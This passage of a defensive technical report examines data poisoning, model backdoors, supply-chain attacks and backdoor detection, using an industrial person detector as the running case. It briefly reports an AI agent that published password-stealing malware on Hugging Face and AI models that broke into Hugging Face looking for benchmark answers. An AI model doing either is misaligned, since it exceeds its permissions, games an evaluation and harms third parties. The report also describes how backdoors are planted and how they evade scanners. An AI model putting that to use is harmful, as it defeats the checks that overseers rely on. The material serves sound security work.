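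The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. The company also considers access to the training data a greater obstacle for attackers than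 the number of poisoned documents they need.

### More harmful behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models further, on clean data only, to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

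When the trigger was a company's name in a folder path, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Counting 32 attempts overstates how reliable a single attempt is, since a result of 92.7% is compatible with each attempt succeeding only 8% of the time, though an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

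Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in the earlier study. The largest model, trained once with the rare string as the trigger, still issued the command for 1.4% of requests. This suggests that making a finished agent take a harmful action requires far more poison than making a raw model produce gibberish, although the studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

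Larger models are not always more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned 0.1% of the training text to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. In a model with 65 million parameters, the increase was 18.6 points before fine-tuning and 7.4 after. The result may differ from Hu and colleagues' because a company preference affects ordinary answers, which clean fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning on clean data without the trigger does much less to remove a backdoor.

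Standard tests can also miss targeted errors. Suppose an attacker adds false claims about the safe dose of one drug to the training text of a medical language model. A benchmark with no questions about that drug would not reveal the error, even if it covered the rest of medicine well.

### Robots and vehicles

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task correctly. Developers often adapt these models to a new task with a few hundred demonstrations or fewer, so a small percentage of the training data can be a single recording.

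*SilentDrift* (2026) describes an attack that requires only the ability to add data. In a simulator, the attack uses one poisoned demonstration per task, or 2% of the total. *State Backdoor* (2026) covers five models and five tasks, with 100 real recordings per task, 10% of them poisoned. Both papers count an attack as successful if the robot fails at its task.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot complete a different task from the one it was instructed to do. For each of four tasks on a real arm, they used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones, with a blue cup as the trigger. When the cup was in view, the arm placed it on a plate instead of following its instructions in 46 of 80 trials. It failed at the instructed task in 72 of those 80 trials, but it also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so not every failure can be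 attributed to the backdoor.

Besides adding two poisoned recordings, these attackers had the model's parameters and controlled its training, so they could make clean and poisoned demonstrations adjust separate parts of the model. In simulation, with 1% of the data poisoned, their method succeeded in 78.2% of trials on average, compared with 15.5% for BackdoorVLA, a 2025 method that mixes poisoned data into ordinary training.

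In one simulated setting, the attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 68.8% without the special training, and to 20.4% with an unoptimised trigger object. An attacker who can only add recordings to the training data and has no copy of the model would probably get results nearer the lower figures. But an attacker in the robot cell only needs the detector to miss a person, which is simpler than making it carry out a long sequence of movements.

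Developers can also unknowingly increase the amount of poisoned data. In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues describe poisoned driving data that looks realistic but biases a model's predictions, so that a hazardous lane change might appear to carry little risk. If developers then use this model to generate synthetic training data, it can reproduce the error in many new examples. The attacker may therefore have controlled only a tiny part of the final model's training data.

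### Who can reach the data

Anyone can publish a web page, but that doesn't put it into a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances of a poisoned comment by following the steps of data collection:

- 3.4% of the pages they examined had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the text from a page.
- 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality.

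Multiplied together, these give each page about a 0.13% chance of entering the training set. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones included, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers simulated the process instead of posting on real sites, and they used the filters of a single open data set, so the figure for a commercial developer could be quite different. Advertisements did not work because their text was missing from the pages that crawlers save.

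Contributed data gives each participant a limited but more certain influence. If a carmaker collects ten million images in equal numbers from 10,000 cars, one owner supplies 1,000 of them. That could be enough for a backdoor, but the carmaker chooses which images to use and labels them itself. If 20 hospitals contribute equally to a data set, an attacker who controls one hospital's records controls 5% of the data and possibly the diagnoses that serve as labels.

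An attacker who has got that far may have easier options. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) regard sending false data to a device in operation as the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect.

Outsourced annotators control the labels but not the pictures, so they can only use a trigger that already appears in the images. Suppose 60 of the robot cell's 50,000 training images show the emblem. If the builders distribute the images at random among 20 annotators, each receives about three with the emblem. If one annotator deletes the boxes in all three, 57 correct images remain, and the best score for a person with the emblem is still 0.95. But if the builders hand out the images in the order they took them, a single annotator might receive all 60. Random distribution is an easy precaution,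 although it does not help if the annotators share an account or work together.

Workers who appear in the pictures can bring a pattern into the workshop while the builders are collecting images, but they cannot change the labels, so any poisoned images they contribute will be correctly labelled.

To poison a closed, in-house data set, an outsider must first break in or recruit an employee. Anyone with write access can change any number of pictures and labels, so access control and signed versions protect the data set better than its size does.

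### What applies to a small safety data set

Some of these results should hold for the robot cell. Good test accuracy does not rule out a backdoor, whether the model classifies digits, detects road signs or generates text. Adding clean images will not reliably dilute the poison unless they contain the trigger. The fine-tuning experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples used data sets closest in size to an industrial one, although they too used language models.

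The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in language models trained from scratch. It does not carry over to a person detector, for which none of these experiments measured the minimum. The cost of poisoning web data is also irrelevant to photographs that the builders took themselves, but it matters for any ready-made model they may have started from.

A small data set has the advantage that people can look at all of it. Checking 50,000 images at five seconds each takes about 70 hours, while reading the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model at 250 words a minute would take one person more than a thousand years. Checking the images would find missing boxes, but probably not a pattern on a correctly labelled floor.

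A small set is most vulnerable in its rare situations. Suppose only 40 of the 50,000 images show somebody lying on the floor. An attacker who deletes the boxes in 30 of them has changed 0.06% of the data, yet the best score for a person lying down falls to 0.25, which may well be below the threshold for stopping the arm. This attack has no trigger, so separately collected test images of people on the floor would expose it. The builders should therefore count their images of each dangerous situation and check the labels most carefully for the situations with the fewest images.

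## Whether models, code and labels from suppliers can be trusted

The builders of the robot cell can inspect their own 50,000 images, but much of the detector will come from other people. They would probably download a model that someone else trained on millions of pictures, adapt it with open-source software, pay a firm to draw the boxes that label their images, and run the result on an accelerator, a chip designed for neural-network arithmetic. An attacker who tampers with any of these can disable the safety function without entering the factory.

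Before installing the detector, the builders run an acceptance test on images for which they know the right answers. The test catches a supplier's poor work fairly well but is much less reliable against an attacker who expects it.

### How tampering gets past an acceptance test

An attacker who alters the parameters of a pretrained model can give it a backdoor that is activated by a trigger in an image. If the system's builders train and test the model only on images without the trigger, their training may not remove the backdoor and their tests won't reveal it.

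The open-source library resizes each picture, runs the model and discards boxes with low scores. Malicious code in the library could also discard the box around the person, so the arm would keep moving even though the model had detected them. If this code stayed inactive until a date after the test, the detector would pass.

If the same firm labels the training and test images, a dishonest employee can corrupt both the detector and its test by leaving the same people unlabelled in both sets. The detector learns to ignore them, and the test counts each miss as correct.

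An accelerator chip often cannot run the trained model directly, so the chipmaker's software first converts it, for example by rounding its parameters to 8-bit whole numbers. If someone has tampered with that software, it could change the model after the builders have tested it on their office computers. The builders therefore need to test the converted model on the chip itself, although this would not expose a malicious circuit that activates only on a rare input.

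### Files that run code when loaded

A model file should contain only numbers, but some common formats can also contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker who hides malicious instructions there succeeds before any acceptance test begins. An engineer who loads a model just to try it out may give the attacker access to the training images and the company's passwords.

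ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how, in November, an AI agent published a supposed language model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data sets. The model came with a program for stealing passwords. If the user had allowed the model's own code to run, the program ran before the computer read any parameters. A second version had no parameters, and the site gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no real victims.

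ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that month and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a remote-control program for Windows, stored after the parameters in a part of the file that ordinary software never reads. All five attacks worked through the text that a language model reads or writes, so they would not have worked on a person detector. The small number found is only limited reassurance, because a search for hidden programs reveals little about backdoors in the parameters themselves.

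Data sets can carry code as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intrusion in July began with a malicious data set that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed uploads. The intruder collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Fortune (2026) later reported that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's models looking for answers to a benchmark test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, but an intruder who replaced a popular one could reach many manufacturers at once.

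### Faults in the memory that holds the parameters

When the detector starts, the computer copies the detector's parameters from storage into working memory. In some memory chips, a program that rapidly rereads one row of cells can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. The program can therefore change parameters it has no permission to write to.

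In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes a parameter from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would outweigh every other number in the calculation. With 8-bit whole numbers, one flip changes a parameter by at most half its range, so an attacker would probably have to flip several well-chosen bits.

The acceptance test misses an attack that flips bits of the model's parameters in memory, because the attack happens after the test and leaves the stored file correct. Error-correcting memory repairs isolated bit flips. The computer can also compare the parameters in memory with an approved fingerprint every few minutes and stop the arm if they differ. Each comparison takes less than a second for a 50-megabyte model.

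Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the detector's computer. An intruder who can do that in the robot cell could probably raise the detector's threshold instead, so the attack is more worrying where several customers share a computer. For the cell, the simplest precaution is to run only the detector's software on that computer.

### The Ultralytics compromise

Ultralytics publishes a Python package for training and running YOLO detectors, the kind of software the robot cell's builders might well use. By December 2024 it had 61 million downloads. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives a timeline of what happened that month, with times in UTC:

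1. In August, a researcher had reported a flaw in the automated system that Ultralytics used to handle changes to its code. The company fixed it the same day and accidentally reintroduced it ten days later.
2. On 4 December, an attacker proposed two changes to the code. The names of the proposals contained commands, and the flawed system carried them out.
3. The commands stole access credentials and corrupted a cache, a store of files that the system reused whenever it built a new release.
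4. At 20:51, the system built version 8.3.41 with malicious code inside and published it on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It stayed there for about 12 hours.
5. The next day, Ultralytics released version 8.3.42, which contained the malicious code too. It was available for an hour.
6. On 7 December, the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the build system. Each was available for about eight hours.

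OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms that the malicious code was only in the released package, so a buyer who read the source code would not have found it.

Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, examined what the code did. The first two versions downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner as soon as the user's software created a YOLO model. The third version sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords. The first 50 Linux machines reported back within 43 seconds, and 44 of them were automated build machines, where nobody was likely to be watching. The fourth version mined cryptocurrency again. Schulz and colleagues found no sign of a tampered model.

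In the robot cell, the mining program would have competed with the detector for processor time, so the arm might have stopped late. But mining is easy to notice. Users complained that their processors were running at 100%, and Google's online programming service blocked some of their accounts for suspected abuse. The attacker could instead have made the package discard certain bounding boxes from the detector's output, which would have used no extra processing power. Users probably wouldn't have noticed that within 12 hours.

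### AI tools compromised in 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many language models. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, five days earlier. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on their software, and the compromised scanner exposed the access token used to publish LiteLLM.

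According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version.

In May, an attack on TanStack, a maker of web-development tools, spread to AI companies. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how attackers corrupted a build cache, much as in the Ultralytics case, and published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack admits that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

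The malware used stolen credentials to infect further packages. One was the Python package of the French AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) reports that the infected version was available for about three hours and stole passwords from Linux computers. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) records that guardrails-ai, a package for checking language model output, was also infected.

These were ordinary software attacks that happened to reach AI developers, which supports the sceptics' case for dealing with intrusions first. None is known to have altered a model, but attackers could use the stolen passwords to begin a poisoning attack.

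### What hashes, signatures and build records prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If even one parameter in a model file changes, the hash will almost certainly change too. Like an ordinary checksum, a hash offers no protection if an attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a secret key that only the supplier holds.

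A matching hash or a valid signature shows that a file has not changed since the supplier hashed or signed it, but not that the file was sound at that time. If a supplier signs a model that contains a backdoor, the signature will still be valid.

The NSA guidance of May 2025 applies these tools to training data. It recommends an append-only record of changes, in which even a cropped or resized image becomes a new entry. Developers verify the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, they abort the training and audit the whole database. The guidance also recommends signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, which is sensible for factory equipment that may run for twenty years.

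The guidance on web data shows that hashes can detect some kinds of tampering but not others. If the compiler of a list of image addresses stores a hash of each picture, anyone who downloads a replacement from an expired address will notice the mismatch and can discard it. Wikipedia, however, publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made, leaving editors no time to correct them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. A hash of the finished copy would not reveal these edits, because they were already in the copy when it was hashed.

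The NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That advice looks weak for backdoors, because in later experiments by Souly and colleagues the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

A build record, or provenance attestation, is a signed statement of which source code and which automated system produced a file. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how such records helped in the Ultralytics case. They showed that the first two malicious versions had come through the company's genuine build system, so investigators knew where to look. The last two versions had no build records because the attacker had used an old, unrevoked access token. A buyer who required build records would have rejected the last two versions but still accepted the first two.

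The malicious TanStack versions also had valid build records. Snyk writes that this was the first supply-chain attack to produce packages that could not be distinguished from legitimate ones by these records, although the first Ultralytics releases seem to have come close. In both cases the records were accurate, because the genuine system had built the malicious files.

### Bills of materials and contracts

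A software bill of materials lists every component of a product with its version. For a learned component, it should also include the pretrained model, the data sets, the labelling firm, the conversion tool, and a hash of each file. The list shortens the search when a component turns out to be compromised, though it doesn't make the components safer. Mistral warned that the infected version of its software might survive in caches, stored builds and installation images. A manufacturer with an accurate list for each robot cell could identify the affected cells in minutes.

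The list can only be as good as the information suppliers provide. Appel cites a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the standard description of a model's training and limits. Fewer than 20% of the cards had an entry on risks and limitations. Established formats for these descriptions also lack a security section, which Appel proposes to add.

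Contracts can fill some of the gaps. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that data sets and models are free from known compromised data. An honest supplier can still certify a model with a backdoor that nobody has discovered. It may be more useful to require suppliers to report intrusions promptly, keep training records for the life of the product, and name subcontractors. A small manufacturer can demand these terms from a labelling firm but is unlikely to get them from a chipmaker, and there is usually nobody to sign a contract for a free model.

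### What a small manufacturer can check

A company with a handful of engineers cannot audit a chip or read through a large library. It can still do quite a lot in a few days:

- **Fix the versions.** A lock file records the exact version and hash of each package, so the build system rejects anything else. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes is not enough.
- **Wait before updating.** PyPI suggests refusing packages less than three days old. The malicious releases of Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Mistral were all gone within 13 hours, so this rule would have kept them out. Urgent security corrections need an exception.
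- **Load unfamiliar files safely.** The engineers can choose formats that hold only numbers, refuse models that bring their own code, and open downloads on a separate computer with no passwords or network connection.
- **Label the test images themselves.** At five seconds an image, checking 5,000 takes about seven hours, and no labelling firm can then hide its omissions in the test.
- **Test what they will ship.** The final test should use the converted model and the same library versions on the actual accelerator. The engineers then sign that exact set of files, and the cell's computer checks the signature at every start.

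The three-day waiting period helps only if someone else notices the problem first. This worked for malware that stole passwords or overloaded processors, but three days may be far too short to catch a library that silently drops a few bounding boxes.

The pretrained model is the hardest part to check. A matching hash shows that the engineers have the file its publisher released, and a file format that stores only numbers keeps it from running code, but the parameters could still contain a backdoor. The engineers could avoid this risk by training from scratch, but with only 50,000 images the detector would probably miss more people. For most small manufacturers, a light curtain is a better use of the money.

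## Whether a poisoned model can be found before it enters service

A light curtain protects workers whether or not the detector has a backdoor. Where no such safeguard is possible, the builders need to find any backdoor before the detector enters service. Ordinary tests won't reveal it, because a backdoored model behaves normally on images without the trigger. The builders can inspect the training data, search the finished model for signs of a backdoor, or train the model in a way that limits what poisoned data can do.

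### What random inspection finds

Suppose an attacker has poisoned m of N training items, and an inspector checks n items at random. The chance of finding at least one poisoned item is about

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

If 250 of 10 million items are poisoned, checking 10,000 finds at least one about 22% of the time. If 100 of 100,000 are poisoned, checking 1,000 finds at least one about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check about 120,000 items in the first case and 3,000 in the second. If 50 of the robot cell's 50,000 images are poisoned, checking 3,000 also gives about a 95% chance and takes a little over four hours at five seconds an image.

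These figures assume that the inspector recognises every poisoned item. If the inspector recognises only one in ten, the 63% falls to about 10%.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers must choose their poisoned examples before the defender decides how to inspect the data and the model. If the builders keep the data and the model, they can re-examine them when better methods appear.

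### Filtering unusual training examples

The inner layers of a neural network turn each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Similar images usually have similar representations. A backdoored model has to detect the trigger, so the representations of poisoned images may form a small group of their own.

In the "spectral" version of this defence, the builders train a model on all the data. For each label, they find the direction in which the model's representations of the examples vary most and discard the examples furthest out in that direction. They then train a new model on the remaining data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) take such filters as a sign that backdoors planted through poisoned data will probably be detectable.

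The filter works less well when there is little poison. Suppose the ordinary examples have a variance of 1 in some direction and the poisoned ones lie 10 units away. If the poison makes up a share ε of the examples, the total variance in that direction is

1 + 100 × ε × (1 − ε)

With 10% poison, the variance is 10, which stands out. With 0.1%, it is only 1.1, and ordinary differences in lighting or clothing could easily produce a larger variance. The filter also needs the training data, so the builders cannot use it on a model they downloaded.

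### Reconstructing the trigger

Builders who have only the finished model can search for an input that would trigger a backdoor. For an image model, software starts with a random patch and adjusts it until the model makes the same error on every picture containing it. A tiny patch that makes a person detector miss everybody is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because detectors that nobody has tampered with can also miss people behind certain patterns.

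The search is harder for language models because software cannot adjust words gradually and the inspector may not know what the backdoor does. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), a joint search for the trigger and its effect oscillates instead of settling on an answer.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On these models, three search methods that adjust the input step by step never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found generic jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's refusals without using the backdoor.

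A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 test set-ups. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves. An inspector who didn't know the trigger and tried only a sample of the vocabulary might never test it. First place could also be meaningless, because in one model 97% of the random tokens produced the same error. In another of the researchers' attacks, the model responded negatively whenever a particular person came up, so there was no trigger word to find.

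Qin, Hua and colleagues used the model's internal activity to look for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a partial success with a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked related phrases first, and although none of them set off the backdoor, they could still help a human inspector decide where to look.

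### A scanner for open-weight language models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a Microsoft scanner for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. It needs no training data and no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and samples its output in 510 different ways. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and often write them out.
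2. Software looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores fragments of these strings by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost independently of the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its output differs from its normal answer.
4. The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and flags the model if its behaviour changes sharply.

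The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. It also found working triggers in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. One of those triggers didn't resemble the original, but inspectors don't need an exact match, because approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be up to about 20%. Even a much lower rate matters when scanning a large collection. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models, a scan of 100,000 models would find about 88 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

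An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It can do this because a backdoored model tends to complete the attacker's text when given only the first token. In Microsoft's comparison on the fixed-sentence task, BAIT found 77% of the backdoored Llama models and the new scanner found 83%.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and the researchers have not tried it on models that also process images. It would be little use on the robot cell's detector, because the detector outputs boxes and scores and so cannot write out its training data.

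### When the attacker knows the method

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers, which would remove one of the clues their scanner uses. They did not test this.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a different method against such an attacker, one that never runs the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted original's parameters from those of the fine-tuned model and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even without a backdoor, it then compares each token's score with that token's scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most is suspected of being part of the trigger.

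The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, each with well under a billion parameters. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew about the method's score and trained eight models to keep it low. The method failed on all eight, while the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. The parameters still contained traces of the trigger, so a revised method might find it, but an attacker could train against that method too.

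Detection may also be less reliable for larger models. Khilar cites research in which a related method of classifying models by their parameters separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only moderately better than chance at 7 billion.

A scanner's published success rate therefore applies mainly to attackers who did not prepare for that scanner. The rate is still useful for models older than the scanner, because nobody could have trained a model in 2024 to evade a method invented in 2026.

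### Scanning internal activity

A defender can watch for the backdoor to become active instead of looking for its trigger. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in laboratory models with planted backdoors, probes scored an imminent attack higher than normal behaviour in over 99% of comparisons. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger.

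But a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it doesn't solve the problem of testing before service. It is more useful as an alarm during operation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that the internal features that respond to a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. Switching off the feature that raised the alarm may therefore leave the backdoor working.

Hughes and colleagues tested how well an attacker could hide a backdoor from methods that look for changes in a model's activity on ordinary inputs. They trained backdoored models to keep this activity close to that of the original model. In smaller models, a backdoor that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time. A backdoor meant to stop the model refusing requests mostly failed, and the largest models they tried lost about half their ability on ordinary tasks. Hiding a backdoor this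 way can therefore make it ineffective or damage the model, unlike the evasion in Khilar's experiment.

### Retraining and pruning

The builders could also try to remove a possible backdoor without finding it. The obvious method, training the model further on clean data, does little because a backdoor causes no errors on images without the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. One of these, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect. A newer method disturbs the model's internal activity, rather than its input, during training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the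 trigger.

Pruning means deleting parts of a network, in the hope that the backdoor occupies parts that ordinary tasks barely need. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of certain components in their models. The success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Deleting 90% raised the success rate of backdoors that made answers negative from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

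For a person detector, a loss of accuracy on that scale would be worse than most backdoors. Even after such a repair, the builders could not be sure the backdoor was gone.

### Guarantees from partitioned training

None of these methods provides a guarantee. Partition-and-vote training, also called deep partition aggregation, provides one without needing to find the poison. The builders split the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, train one sub-model on each part, and have the sub-models vote on every input. Each poisoned item goes into only one part, so it can affect only one sub-model.

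Suppose 1,000 sub-models vote on whether an image shows a person. "Person" gets 620 votes, "empty" gets 300, and the other 80 sub-models give no clear answer. At worst, one poisoned item changes a vote from "person" to "empty", which reduces the lead of 320 by two. After 159 poisoned items, "person" would still win by 461 to 459, but one more could produce a tie. The answer is therefore certain to hold against up to 159 poisoned items, whatever they contain.

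The guarantee is calculated separately for each answer, and a vote of 510 to 480 would hold against only 14 items. It also assumes that adding an item does not move others to a different part. If the rule assigns images to parts by their content, altering an image can remove it from one part and add it to another, so each alteration counts twice.

Splitting the data this way can greatly reduce accuracy, especially when there is little data. If the robot cell's builders divided 50,000 images among 1,000 sub-models, each would learn from only 50. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50,000 images showed somebody lying on the floor. At most 40 sub-models would have seen such an image, so the majority could easily miss a person lying there, and a guarantee that this wrong answer hadn't changed would be useless.

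Training need not take much more computation in total, since each sub-model sees only a thousandth of the data. But the cell's computer would have to run all 1,000 sub-models on every image, which would take 50 seconds at 50 milliseconds each, so the builders would need far smaller models or far more hardware. With ten sub-models, each would learn from 5,000 images, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only four poisoned items.

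The builders could improve accuracy by starting every sub-model from the same pretrained model, but poison in that model would then affect all the sub-models. The guarantee would cover only the images the builders added.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

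The first construction works with any classifier. The attacker adds a small part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. If it does, this part overrides the classifier and gives the answer the attacker wants. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. No acceptance test can therefore expose this backdoor, however many images it uses, but an expert who examines the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

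The second construction withstands even a full examination of the parameters. It applies to a network that passes its input x through a layer of features of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where training leaves the randomly chosen numbers g and b unchanged. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but secretly draws g from a slightly different distribution. For a secret key k, g·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign, which reverses the network's answer. Without k, the numbers look random. Telling them apart from honest ones would require solving lattice problems, which concern finding short distances in regular grids of points with many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

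Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for a more common type of network with one hidden layer. The backdoor is undetectable as long as it is hard to find a weak hidden pattern in random data.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further, but only for deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input and later layers that do not amplify or suppress differences too strongly. The backdoored and honest versions of these networks have almost the same probability distribution, so no test could reliably distinguish them, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which could hide something that ought to change the result.

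### Whether the assumptions still hold

The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that lattice and hidden-pattern problems have no efficient solution. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, would break these assumptions, but no one knows whether one exists. An algorithm that was faster than earlier ones but still not efficient would not by itself break them.

Lattice cryptography came under more direct attack in 2026. In August, the cryptographer Daniel Simon posted a draft claiming an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem against the approach and knew of no meaningful way around it. Simon revised the draft in October. Neither side described a practical attack on standard lattice encryption. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude AI Finds New Weaknesses in Post-Quantum Cryptography and AES* reports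 that an AI found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, but a weakness in one scheme does not make lattice problems easy in general.

The assumptions therefore still stand, though nobody has proved them. If the lattice assumption failed, the cosine backdoor could become detectable. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain hidden, because its concealment does not depend on computing power, but its owner would no longer be the only one able to find similar inputs.

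### What the theorem leaves out

The undetectability proofs do not cover every model or every attacker. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof against full examination applies only to single-layer networks whose parameters come from a known random distribution. The parameters of an ordinary trained detector have no known distribution. The same paper extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, its evidence comes from tests against several defences.

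All these constructions require an attacker who controls the parameters or the random numbers used in training. A dishonest labeller or someone who slips images into the data set controls neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned data cannot have this kind of protection. An attacker cannot plant a rule for recognising triggers this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

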